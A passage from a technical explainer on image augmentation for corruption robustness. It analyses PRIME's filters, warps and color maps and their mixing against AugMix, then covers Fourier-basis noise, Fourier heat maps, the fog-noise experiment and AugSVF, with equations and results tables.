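With *n* = 224, *c* = 10 and *T* = 0.0001, the formula gives δ² = 0.785 × 50,176 × 0.0001 × 2.303, or about 9.1, so the displacement is about 3 pixels. The formula is an approximation for large *c*, and summing the modes directly gives 2.6 pixels. Most of the displacement comes from the broad waves. The standard deviation of the coefficient is 1.6 pixels for the broadest mode but only 0.2 pixels for the mode with *i* = *j* = 7.

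Petrini and colleagues compared how much a network's output changed under a warp with a typical displacement of one pixel and under random noise that altered the picture equally. Before training, the two changes were about the same. After ordinary training, the squared change in modern networks was generally 10 to 100 times smaller for the warp than for the noise. They suggested that the warps could also serve as data augmentation, since they are easy to generate and do not depend on the dataset. But if ordinary training already makes a network fairly tolerant of small warps, the network may learn less from warped training pictures. That could help explain why warps alone improve corruption accuracy less than filters or color maps do.

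### How far a warp can go without folding the picture

Warps should bend a picture without folding or tearing it, so that every point of the original appears exactly once. A smooth transformation with a smooth inverse, called a *diffeomorphism*, does this. Along a single row of pixels, the new picture takes its color at position *r* from a displaced point in the original, and that point must keep moving right as *r* increases. If the displacement falls faster than *r* rises, the point moves back to the left, and the new picture shows a strip of the original three times, once mirrored.

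For a single sine wave of amplitude *a* with *i* half-waves, the steepest slope is π*ia*, and folding begins when this exceeds 1. Finer warps must therefore be weaker to avoid folding. On a row of 224 pixels, the displacement can reach 71 pixels with one half-wave, but only 7 with ten and 0.7 with a hundred.

The same trade-off applies to the random warps. For large *c*, their squared gradient norm is (π³/8)*c*²*T*. Folds are unlikely at any given point when this is much less than 1, or when

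$$T \ll \frac{8/\pi^3}{c^2}.$$

For *c* = 10, the right-hand side is 0.0026, which is 26 times the temperature in the example above. But a single fold anywhere spoils the warp, and a picture has many points, so Petrini and colleagues also measured the worst point in each of many random warps. This gave a stricter limit, $T < 4/(\pi^3c^2\ln c)$, or 0.00056 for *c* = 10. At that limit, about half of the warps are free of folds, and at much lower temperatures nearly all are.

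They also required $T > 1/(\pi n^2 \ln c)$, because displacements of less than half a pixel depend heavily on the interpolation method. For *n* = 224 and *c* = 10, the permitted temperatures run from about 0.000003 to 0.00056, and the displacements from half a pixel to 7 pixels. The *warping.warp* module in diffy-ml includes a function that calculates the permitted range from the image size and the cutoff.

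### The published cutoffs do not fit these limits

At the upper temperature limit, the displacement is *n*/(π*c*) pixels. If the cutoff *c* exceeds 2*n*/π, this displacement is less than half a pixel and no temperature satisfies both limits. That threshold is about 143 for a 224-pixel picture and 20 for a 32-pixel one.

PRIME's published cutoffs are 500 for ImageNet and 100 for CIFAR. Modas and colleagues write that they followed the values proposed by Petrini and colleagues and drew the strength from the range calculated for each cutoff. But Petrini and colleagues used much lower cutoffs in their measurements, 3 to 30 for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for smaller images. At PRIME's cutoffs, the lower temperature limit is 12 times the upper one for ImageNet and 24 times for CIFAR.

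Cutoffs this high also exclude no waves. A wave in a 224-pixel picture can have at most 224 half-waves in each direction, so the square root of *i*² + *j*² never exceeds 317. For CIFAR, the maximum is 45. The published values would make more sense as upper limits, with the program drawing a smaller cutoff for each picture, but Modas and colleagues present them as the settings themselves. The strengths given for their example pictures are puzzling too. They run from 0.5 to 4, but in the formula's units, even a strength of 0.5 with the lowest cutoff shown would displace pixels by more than the width of the picture.

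The discrepancy affects how the warped images look. With a cutoff of 10, a warp bends the image gently, while without an effective cutoff, a warp that moves pixels by about half a pixel mostly jitters neighboring pixels against each other, which looks more like frosted glass. Anyone who reimplements PRIME from the published description has to choose between the two, and gentle bending better fits the method's smoothness assumption.

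### Color maps

A color map changes each color value by an amount that depends only on the value itself:

$$\gamma(x)(r) = x(r) + \sum_{n=0}^{K}\beta_n\odot\sin\!\big(\pi n\,x(r)\big), \qquad \beta_n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I_3).$$

The symbol ⊙ means that red, green and blue each have their own coefficients. The result resembles the tone curves in photo-editing software, which map each brightness to a new one. The sines are zero at 0 and 1, so black stays black and white stays white. Between those points, the sines bend the curve up and down, and the sine of frequency *n* has *n* half-waves.

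Suppose only the wave with *n* = 1 is present, with coefficients of 0.05 for red, 0 for green and −0.05 for blue. A mid-gray pixel, with the value 0.5 in each channel, becomes (0.55, 0.50, 0.45), a slightly warm gray. Darker and lighter grays shift less.

All the color coefficients have the same variance because dividing it by *n*², as in the warp derivation, would make the maps almost imperceptible. With σ = 0.05, frequencies 100 to 119 together shift a color by about 40 gray levels on a scale from 0 to 255, but would shift it by only about 0.4 of a level if the variance were divided by *n*². Constant variance follows from limiting the average squared color shift instead of its slope.

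Modas and colleagues found that a large *K*, of around 500, was important for covering a wide range of distortions in ImageNet pictures. A 224×224 color picture has about 150,000 values, so storing all 500 sines for each value at once as 32-bit numbers would take about 300 megabytes per picture, or 77 gigabytes for a training batch of 256. PRIME therefore uses only 20 consecutive frequencies at a time, starting from a random point in the range, which reduces the memory needed for the batch to about 3 gigabytes. CIFAR pictures are small enough to use all ten of their frequencies at once.

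This makes the color maps much weaker than the formula implies, although Modas and colleagues describe it as a slight modification. The standard deviation of the shift is about σ√(*N*/2) for *N* frequencies. At σ = 0.05, that is 0.16 with 20 frequencies and 0.79 with 500. Using all 500 at the same σ would push mid-gray past black or white more than half the time, so the published σ only makes sense with the band of 20.

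### Why high color frequencies act like noise

A low-frequency wave shifts similar colors by similar amounts, while a high-frequency wave can shift two neighboring gray levels in opposite directions. The table shows how a single wave with a coefficient of 0.05 shifts five neighboring gray levels.

| Original level | After a wave with *n* = 2 | After a wave with *n* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 108.0 | 112.5 |
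| 101 | 108.7 | 93.0 |
| 102 | 109.5 | 102.0 |
| 103 | 110.2 | 111.0 |
| 104 | 111.0 | 91.5 |

An area of sky whose pixels vary between 100 and 104 looks uniform. The slow wave brightens the area almost evenly. The fast wave spreads the same pixels over a range of 21 levels, so slight variations from the camera sensor become visible speckle. The speckle is colored because each color channel has its own coefficients. PRIME can thus train a network on noisy-looking pictures without adding noise.

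Color maps only partly resemble real noise, because they shift all pixels of the same value in a channel by the same amount, whereas Gaussian noise shifts every pixel independently. A uniform area therefore stays uniform, and a smooth computer-generated gradient turns into stripes instead of speckle. The noise-like effect depends on small variations already in the photograph. Most photographs have plenty of these, but heavy compression can remove them.

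For ordinary 8-bit pictures, about half of the 500 frequencies are redundant. Color values in such pictures are multiples of 1/255, so for the level *k*

$$\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi(510-n)k}{255}\Big) = \sin\!\Big(2\pi k-\frac{\pi n k}{255}\Big) = -\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi n k}{255}\Big).$$

Frequencies 310 and 500 therefore have the same effect as frequencies 200 and 10, respectively, with the sign reversed. The reversal doesn't change the distribution, since positive and negative coefficients are equally likely. Frequency 255 has no effect, because its sine is zero at every level. A cutoff of 254 would allow the same individual waves as PRIME's 500. This is consistent with the finding that a large *K* matters, but suggests that the benefit comes from frequencies up to 254. The equivalence fails when a filter or warp has already altered the image, because the values no longer lie on the 8-bit scale.

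The color maps for CIFAR have at most ten half-waves between black and white, so even the fastest wave takes 51 gray levels to complete a cycle, and neighboring levels shift by almost the same amount. At full strength, the typical shift is about 6 levels, compared with 40 for ImageNet. The maps therefore change tint and contrast slightly but do not create speckle. PRIME still makes networks much more accurate on noisy CIFAR pictures, so the improvement must come mainly from something else, perhaps the random filters, many of which amplify fine detail.

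## Composing and mixing the primitives

A single filter, warp or color map produces only one kind of distortion, and a strong filter often turns whole areas black or white. PRIME therefore applies several primitives in a row, does this three times with new random draws, and blends the three results with the original image. As in AugMix, the blending adds variety and keeps each image close to the original.

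### The algorithm

Each time a photograph comes up in training, the program takes these steps:

1. Keep an unaltered copy of the photograph, *x*.
2. Start three chains, each from its own copy of the photograph.
3. Fill three slots in each chain. For every slot, pick the identity (which does nothing), a filter, a warp or a color map, with equal probability. Draw a strength σ uniformly between that primitive's minimum and maximum, draw the random coefficients, and apply the transformation to the output of the slot before. The results are $\tilde x_1$, $\tilde x_2$ and $\tilde x_3$.
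4. Draw four weights that add up to one, $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_3$, from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, as in AugMix.
5. Return the weighted sum

$$\tilde x = \lambda_0 x + \lambda_1 \tilde x_1 + \lambda_2 \tilde x_2 + \lambda_3 \tilde x_3 .$$

Chains vary in effective length because a step can be the identity, which leaves the image unchanged. Three real transformations occur in 42% of chains, two in another 42%, one in 14% and none in under 2%, for an average of 2.25.

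The order of transformations in a chain matters, partly because pixel values are clipped after each one. For example, if a filter turns a plain wall completely white, a color map applied afterward has no effect on the wall, since color maps leave pure black and pure white unchanged. If the color map comes first, it can turn slight variations in the wall into speckle, which the filter may then amplify.

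### One picture, worked through

Take six neighboring pixels near the middle of a grayscale photograph, where a dark area (0.2) meets a bright one (0.8). The rows above and below look the same. Suppose the program draws the following:

- **Chain 1:** identity, filter, identity. The filter has a strength of about 2, the middle of its range. With the identity part included, its weights are −4 for the left neighbor, 4 for the pixel itself and −2 for the right neighbor.
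- **Chain 2:** warp, color map, identity. The warp moves this part of the picture one pixel to the left. The color map changes 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.7.
- **Chain 3:** color map, identity, warp. The color map changes 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.9. The warp moves this part one pixel to the right.
- **Weights:** 0.3 for the original and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three chains.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
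|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chain 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chain 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Result | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The fourth pixel of the result, for example, is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.71. The filter alone would have left a thin line on a black background. The blend retains both areas but reduces the contrast between them from 0.60 to 0.40. It also softens the edge and adds a faint bright rim along it.

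### Similarities to AugMix and differences

PRIME has the same basic structure as AugMix, as Modas and colleagues acknowledge. Apart from the operations themselves, the main difference is the weight given to the original image. AugMix draws this weight separately, and by default it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. PRIME draws all four weights together, so the original gets 25% on average instead of 50%. The original makes up more than half of the mix in one out of eight PRIME images, compared with half of AugMix images.

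PRIME's blended images therefore differ more from the original than AugMix's do. If each chain changes the image by the same amount and the changes are unrelated, the typical change after blending is 55% of that amount with PRIME's weights and 41% with AugMix's.

Modas compares AugMix and PRIME without the JSD loss on the corrupted version of ImageNet-100, where AugMix reaches 55.2% accuracy and PRIME reaches 68.8%. The procedures are otherwise very similar, so most of this gap probably comes from the operations, although the smaller share of the original image in PRIME's mix may contribute.

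The best share of the original image seems to depend on the task. In the thesis, Modas also used PRIME to train networks that judge how full a cup or glass is, with a separate Beta-distributed weight for the original, as in AugMix. Each of three data splits held out containers of unfamiliar shape or color for validation. Results were best when the original received an average of about 17% of the weight in two splits and 25% in the third. Compared with drawing the weights uniformly, the best setting raised validation accuracy by about 2 points in the first two splits and 9 in the third. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the setting was chosen using the same validation images.

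Longer chains did not always help in that task. Raising the number of slots from one to three improved accuracy from 82.7% to 84.9% in one division and from 67.9% to 75.0% in another, but lowered it from 73.4% to 68.9% in the third. Modas suggests that several transformations in a row destroyed important information in the third division. For AugMix on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues found that neither the number of chains nor their length made much difference.

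### What averaging does to filters

Averaging filters yields another filter, as long as no value has to be clipped. If each chain contains a single filter with random part $\omega'_i$, the blend is

$$\lambda_0 x + \sum_{i=1}^{3}\lambda_i\, x * (\delta + \omega'_i) = x * \Big(\delta + \sum_{i=1}^{3}\lambda_i\,\omega'_i\Big),$$

because the weights add up to one. The new filter has the same size as the old ones and usually smaller coefficients. Blending one filtered copy with the original, at a weight of 25% for the copy, turns a filter of strength 4 into one of strength 1. So far, mixing achieves nothing that a weaker filter could not.

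Most of PRIME's filters push plain mid-gray areas below black or above white. PRIME clips each filtered copy before blending it, so those areas enter the blend as flat black or white.

Suppose an image shows a wall of brightness 0.8 and a roof of brightness 0.3. If 40% of the original is blended with 60% of a filtered copy in which both are white, their brightnesses become 0.92 and 0.72. The picture is paler and its contrast falls from 0.5 to 0.2, much as in fog. If the blend is instead 40% original, 30% a copy in which both are white and 30% a copy in which both are black, the brightnesses become 0.62 and 0.42. The contrast again falls to 0.2, but the average brightness hardly changes.

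This probably explains why, as Modas and colleagues observed, blends of filtered pictures with the original resemble the benchmark's brightness, contrast, frost and fog corruptions. A single 3×3 filter multiplies every uniform area by the same factor, so it can't lower the contrast between large areas without also changing their average brightness.

### What averaging does to warps

Averaging warped copies of an image combines up to four different points of the original at each position, so an edge appears as several fainter, slightly displaced copies. The result is generally not a warp of the original, and its blur looks more like a multiple exposure than an out-of-focus photo.

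Spatial frequencies make the difference exact. Suppose the blend consists equally of the original and a copy shifted by *d* pixels. A grating with *f* cycles per pixel along the direction of the shift keeps a fraction

$$|\cos(\pi f d)|$$

of its strength. For a shift of two pixels, stripes that repeat every four pixels vanish, because the bright stripes of one copy fall on the dark stripes of the other. Stripes that repeat every two pixels line up again and survive in full, whereas an ordinary blur would weaken these finest stripes most. With several copies, and shifts that vary across the picture, few fine patterns survive everywhere.

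Modas and colleagues report that some blends of warped pictures look identical to zoom blur. The resemblance makes sense because ImageNet-C produces zoom blur by averaging copies of a photograph enlarged by different amounts. PRIME blends at most four copies, and its warps leave the borders in place, so it can imitate zoom blur only roughly and mainly toward the middle of the picture.

### What averaging does to color maps

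As with filters, before clipping, the average of several color maps is another color map with smaller shifts. For ImageNet, each map uses a band of 20 neighboring frequencies, so a blend of three can contain up to 60 frequencies from three separate bands, which no single sampled map can contain.

The color maps produce the speckle, and mixing mostly makes it fainter, although Modas and colleagues credit mixing with making the pictures look noisy. When the color-mapped image has a weight of 25% in the mix, the typical shift at full strength falls from about 40 gray levels to about 10. The photograph then stays clearly visible beneath the speckle, as it does under moderate sensor noise.

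### Blends that imitate particular corruptions

The supplement by Modas and colleagues shows pictures from both methods beside the corruptions they resemble:

| Method | Ingredients of the blend | Similar corruption |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | original, one filtered copy | frost |
| PRIME | original, two filtered copies | fog |
| PRIME | two warped copies | glass blur |
| PRIME | original, one copy warped twice | elastic distortion |
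| PRIME | original, one color-mapped copy | shot noise |
| PRIME | one filtered copy, one color-mapped copy | snow |
| AugMix | original, two shifted copies | defocus blur |
| AugMix | one sheared copy, two shifted copies | motion blur |
| AugMix | original, one solarized copy (bright tones inverted) | impulse noise |

These examples show that the blends can come close to a corruption, but not how often they do. Modas and colleagues describe some of the examples as careful combinations, and a random draw seldom gives almost all the weight to the right two or three components.

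Modas and colleagues attribute much of PRIME's improvement on particular corruptions to mixing. They don't report the accuracy of a network trained on PRIME images without mixing, which would test this directly. The closest evidence is from AugMix's component tests, where mixing clearly reduced the error. But more mixing can hurt. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with Mixup, which blends two different images, the error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%.

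### How much each primitive contributes

Modas and colleagues tested every combination of the three primitives to separate their effects. For each one, they trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on ImageNet-100 without the JSD loss. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Primitives | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 88.0 |
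| Warp | 53.8 | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 87.0 |
| Color map | 59.9 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 86.9 |
| Filter | 64.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 87.3 |
| Warp and color map | 63.3 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 86.2 |
| Filter and warp | 64.5 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| Filter and color map | 67.5 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 65.3 | 74.2 | 87.1 |
| All three | 68.8 | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 87.1 |

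Filters are the most useful single primitive. Alone, they raise corruption accuracy by 14.4 points, about three quarters of the gain from all three primitives combined. They also provide almost all the robustness to weather corruptions. Adding them to warps and color maps raises accuracy on weather corruptions by nearly 10 points, while color maps alone leave it slightly below the baseline. This is consistent with clipped and blended filters imitating fog and frost.

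Modas and colleagues write that filters mainly help against blur, weather and digital corruptions, but their results show a much larger gain on noise, from 27.3% to 60.7%. Color maps do even better on noise, and the two together reach 77.2%.

The three primitives together gain 19.1 points. More than half of this gain comes from noise, although only three of the 15 corruptions are noise. Blur improves least, by 9.7 points.

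Warps are the best single primitive against blur, but adding them to filters and color maps gains only 1.3 points overall and 2.6 points on blur. Filters and color maps alone give 93% of the full gain. Modas and colleagues call all three transformations essential, but they are essential only for reaching the best score. Their table has one figure for each combination and no measure of variation between training runs, so part of the 1.3 points could be chance.

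The experiment may understate what warps contribute. If the program picks from a longer list when it includes warps, the average numbers of filters and color maps per chain each fall from 1 to 0.75. The benefit of warps would then have to outweigh this loss before the results showed any gain. The published cutoff can be read as producing either gentle bending or pixel-level jitter, which might help against different corruptions, so the result also depends on which kind of warp the program used.

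### How diverse the pictures are and how close they come to the corruptions

The maximum-entropy argument covers each primitive separately, so Modas and colleagues tested the blended images experimentally. To compare diversity, they made 100 versions of each of three photographs with AugMix and 100 with PRIME, and used two prepared versions of each from DeepAugment. They passed these through a trained ResNet-50 and plotted the network's internal features in two dimensions. PRIME's versions were more spread out than those of AugMix or DeepAugment. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three photographs and DeepAugment had so few versions of each.

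In a larger experiment, Modas and colleagues measured how close the augmented training images come to ImageNet-C. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and made all 75 corrupted copies of each, along with 100 augmented versions, roughly as many as a network sees in 100 passes through the training set. For every corrupted copy, they looked for the most similar augmented version of the same photograph.

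To measure similarity, they used SimCLRv2, a network that learned from images without labels. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, its *features*, and visually similar pictures tend to have similar features. If φ stands for these features, the distance between a corrupted copy $\hat x$ and an augmented version $\tilde x$ is

$$1 - \frac{\phi(\hat x)\cdot\phi(\tilde x)}{\|\phi(\hat x)\|\,\|\phi(\tilde x)\|},$$

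which is 0 when the two feature lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. The table summarizes the smallest distance for each of the 75,000 corrupted copies, in thousandths.

| Augmentation | Average | 5th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 25.38 | 0.33 | 6.44 | 17.44 |
| AugMix without mixing | 20.57 | 0.17 | 3.56 | 10.71 |
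| AugMix | 17.48 | 0.11 | 2.61 | 8.37 |
| PRIME without mixing | 10.61 | 0.04 | 1.88 | 7.11 |
| PRIME | 7.71 | 0.08 | 1.61 | 5.76 |

On this measure, the choice of operations matters more than mixing. Without mixing, replacing AugMix's operations with PRIME's cuts the average distance to the corruptions from 20.57 to 10.61. Mixing reduces the distance by a further 27% for PRIME and 15% for AugMix.

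Modas and colleagues conclude that PRIME's images come twice as close to the corrupted copies as AugMix's do. This is true of the average distance, but the median falls less, from 2.61 with AugMix to 1.61 with PRIME. In every row, the average is above the 75th percentile, so it depends largely on a minority of corrupted copies that are very far from their nearest match. Much of PRIME's advantage therefore comes from corrupted copies that AugMix's images don't resemble.

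For blur, however, AugMix's images look more like the blurred copies than PRIME's do in the example matches that Modas and colleagues show. AugMix can shift and shear a whole image, and averaging the results imitates camera motion better than PRIME's warps, which hold the borders fixed.

Mixing also makes the closest matches slightly worse. At the 5th percentile, the distance is 0.04 for unmixed PRIME pictures and 0.08 for mixed ones. Modas and colleagues consider the difference insignificant and expect that more photographs would smooth it out. It may also have a systematic cause, because some mild corruptions probably resemble a single weak transformation, which an unmixed chain can produce on its own, while a blend nearly always includes traces of others.

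The experiment supports only the claim that, for most corrupted copies, PRIME produces at least one fairly similar picture during training. It does not measure how common such pictures are, since one good match among 100 gets full credit even if the other 99 resemble no real corruption. SimCLRv2 also biases the comparison, because it learned to give similar features to differently cropped, recolored and blurred versions of the same photograph and may partly miss such changes.

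The distances also measure similarity only to the benchmark's own 15 corruptions. Training on those corruptions would bring the distance close to zero, but might not help with any others. A small distance therefore helps explain a high score on ImageNet-C, if similarity is what makes a network robust, but it is not evidence that PRIME covers corruptions in general.

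## Sinusoidal noise as a test of models and as training data

ImageNet-C tests a network only on the corruptions its designers chose. A more systematic test adds sinusoidal gratings to the test images, one frequency and direction at a time. Adding the same gratings to training images improves accuracy on ordinary corruptions as well as on gratings.

### Fourier-basis noise

*Fourier-basis noise* is a single grating added to an image. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, give an explicit formula. For a picture of *n* × *n* pixels, the grating with $k_x$ cycles across and $k_y$ cycles down is

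$$U(x,y) = A\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi (k_x x + k_y y)}{n} - \phi\Big).$$

The phase φ shifts the stripes sideways, and *A* sets their strength. Yin and colleagues define the same pattern through its Fourier transform, which is zero everywhere except at one position (*i*, *j*) and its mirror image. They scale the pattern $U_{i,j}$ so that its squared values add up to one, and then compute

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

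for each color channel, where *v* is the norm of the noise and *r* is randomly +1 or −1. For nearly all gratings, $A = v\sqrt{2}/n$. A norm of 4 on a CIFAR picture therefore moves pixels by up to 45 gray levels out of 255, which Soklaski and colleagues consider about as disruptive to the eye as the harshest benchmark corruptions. A norm of 15.7 on a 224×224 picture moves them by up to 25 levels.

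PRIME's random filters, by contrast, only rescale gratings already in the picture. In the earlier picture, the stripes alternate between 0.3 above and 0.3 below gray. A filter that multiplies the amplitude at this frequency by 0.4 reduces the stripes to 0.12. Adding a grating of strength 0.1 at the same frequency changes them to 0.4 or 0.2, depending on its sign. If the picture is plain gray, adding the grating creates stripes of 0.1, while the filter creates none.

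PRIME uses sines in its warps and color maps, but these don't add gratings to the image. A plain gray picture stays plain, except at its edges, under PRIME's filters, warps and color maps, so Fourier-basis noise adds a kind of change that PRIME lacks.

### How a Fourier heat map works

Yin and colleagues used these gratings to map a network's weak points:

1. Choose a norm *v* and one position in the Fourier grid.
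2. Add the corresponding grating to every test image.
3. Record the network's error rate on the altered images.
4. Repeat this for every position and color the grid by error rate, with the lowest frequencies in the center.

Mirrored positions describe the same grating, so about 500 gratings cover the whole grid for a 32×32 picture. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a norm of 4 and 1,000 test images. For ImageNet they used a norm of 15.7 and the full validation set, but tested only the 63×63 positions closest to the center.

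Networks with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some gratings of norm 15.7 cut accuracy to below 30%, and some of norm 24 to below 10%, although a person could still recognize the pictures. Making such a grating requires no knowledge of the network, so anyone could use one as a simple attack.

Training on images with added Gaussian noise of varying strength made the networks much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest. *Adversarial training*, which uses small changes calculated to make the network fail, had the same effect. When Yin and colleagues tested noise confined to a 3×3 block of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

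The same trade-off appears on common corruptions. The table gives the percent accuracy of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. The ordinary network is the baseline for the mCE.

| | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
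| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

These 15 corruptions include speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost, so the averages aren't directly comparable with those in other papers.

Training on Gaussian noise raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but hardly improved the mCE, because the mCE divides a network's errors on each corruption by the baseline's. The ordinary network's error rate on fog was only 10%, and noise training raised it to 28%, which counts as a corruption error of 280.

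Yin and colleagues also tested the frequency explanation without adding noise in training, by training a network on images passed through a fixed low-pass filter. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise and from 84.6% to 90.6% on defocus blur, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. Removing high frequencies was thus enough to reproduce much of the trade-off. A high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, most on the high-frequency ones.

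### AutoAugment as early evidence for variety

If training on one kind of noise improves robustness at some frequencies and reduces it at others, training on many kinds of change might avoid the loss. Yin and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations selected for clean accuracy by an automatic search. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark contains both. AutoAugment still improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation and had the best average of the four networks. On 12 ImageNet-C corruptions, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 50.9% to 58.8%. Gaussian noise training came close on average, at 57.4%, but lowered accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 47.4%, while AutoAugment raised it to 65.3%.

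This result came before AugMix and PRIME and supports their premise. But it doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because AutoAugment differs from noise training in both the kinds and the number of transformations. The network trained with AutoAugment also did worse than the ordinary network at some frequencies in the heat map.

Training on a variety of corruptions can help only a little with a new one. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. These networks were more accurate than the ordinary network on 12 of the 13 corruptions the researchers could test this way. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, but the training set still contained other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6% after training on a dozen or so other corruptions, several of them closely related to one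 another. AutoAugment, which uses a set of general-purpose transformations, reached 94.6% on fog.

### The fog-noise experiment

Since noise training makes networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions, low-frequency noise might be expected to do the same for fog. Yin and colleagues tried this with what they call *fog noise*. They first measured how strongly the benchmark's fog changes each frequency of a CIFAR-10 image on average. They then built random noise with the same average strength at every frequency:

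$$\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad g_{ij} \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma_{ij}^2),$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ matches the typical size of fog's change at position (*i*, *j*). They trained a network on images with this noise and tested it on the benchmark's fog. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
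| Training on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Training on fog noise made the network worse on fog at every severity, by 28 points at the harshest. Its heat map showed that it had become more robust to low-frequency gratings, as intended, but this robustness did not transfer to the fog that the gratings were supposed to represent.

Accuracy drops much faster when one removes a photograph's low frequencies, which carry most of its energy, than when one removes the high ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can therefore learn to ignore fine detail with little loss of accuracy, but can't easily ignore the coarse layout of a picture. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

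The average spectrum also leaves out where the stripes fall and how the change relates to the picture, which probably matter. It only measures how strongly a corruption changes each frequency. Fog, for example, lowers contrast, among other things. Halving the contrast of stripes that deviate by 0.3 from gray always leaves stripes of 0.15 in the same places. Noise of equal strength adds 0.15 in some draws and subtracts it in others, so the stripes end up at 0.45 or 0.15. The noise also creates stripes in areas that had none. A network trained on such noise may learn to rely less on coarse patterns, which are most of what remains visible in fog. PRIME's blends of clipped filters lower contrast but keep the layout, so they may prepare a network for fog better than noise whose spectrum matches fog's exactly.

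More recent work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also emphasizes the position of the stripes. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Answer, Different Representations* that rotating or rescaling an image can largely preserve the strength of its frequencies while disrupting their alignment. They argue that this misalignment between coarse and fine detail explains the models' failures better than simple reliance on low frequencies does.

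Average spectra are still useful for prediction in some settings. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) predicts a corruption's effect on a vision-language model from the overlap between the corruption's spectrum and the frequencies that the model's attention emphasizes. In a pilot with 100 samples, ignoring the direction of the stripes reduced predictive power only slightly. But predicting which corruptions will harm a given model is easier than designing noise that protects against them.

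### Adding gratings to AugMix

Soklaski and colleagues added gratings to AugMix's list of operations instead of training on them alone. They call the result AugSVF, for spatial, vision and Fourier operations. The "vision" operations change colors, such as by posterizing. When a chain includes a grating, the program draws a norm between 1 and 2, a frequency, a direction and one of three phases. It chooses the frequencies evenly, because picking positions in the Fourier grid at random would mostly produce fine stripes.

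They trained Wide ResNets with the JSD loss and averaged four runs for each combination of operations. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Operations | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 53.6 |
| Gratings | 6.3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 46.4 |
| Spatial | 5.6 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 42.0 |
| Spatial and gratings | 5.9 | 11.6 | 27.5 | 38.6 |
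| Standard AugMix | 5.1 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 36.3 |
| AugMix and four operations close to the benchmark | 5.1 | 10.9 | 23.5 | 35.5 |
| AugMix and gratings (AugSVF) | 5.2 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 34.8 |

Gratings alone, blended in AugMix's usual way, removed a third of the errors on CIFAR-10-C. They lowered the error by 3.6 points when added to the spatial operations but by only 1.0 point when added to the full AugMix, so the color operations apparently provide some of the same robustness. Error on clean images rose slightly in every comparison.

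The second-to-last row is a control for the possibility that any longer list of operations would help. It adds brightness, color, contrast and sharpness changes, which should have an unfair advantage because they overlap with the benchmark's corruptions. They made no difference on CIFAR-10-C, but on CIFAR-100-C they lowered the error by 0.8 points, about half as much as the gratings did. The control is therefore good evidence for gratings on CIFAR-10-C and weaker evidence on CIFAR-100-C. The gratings also made the networks' confidence match their accuracy more closely, while the four extra operations had the opposite effect.

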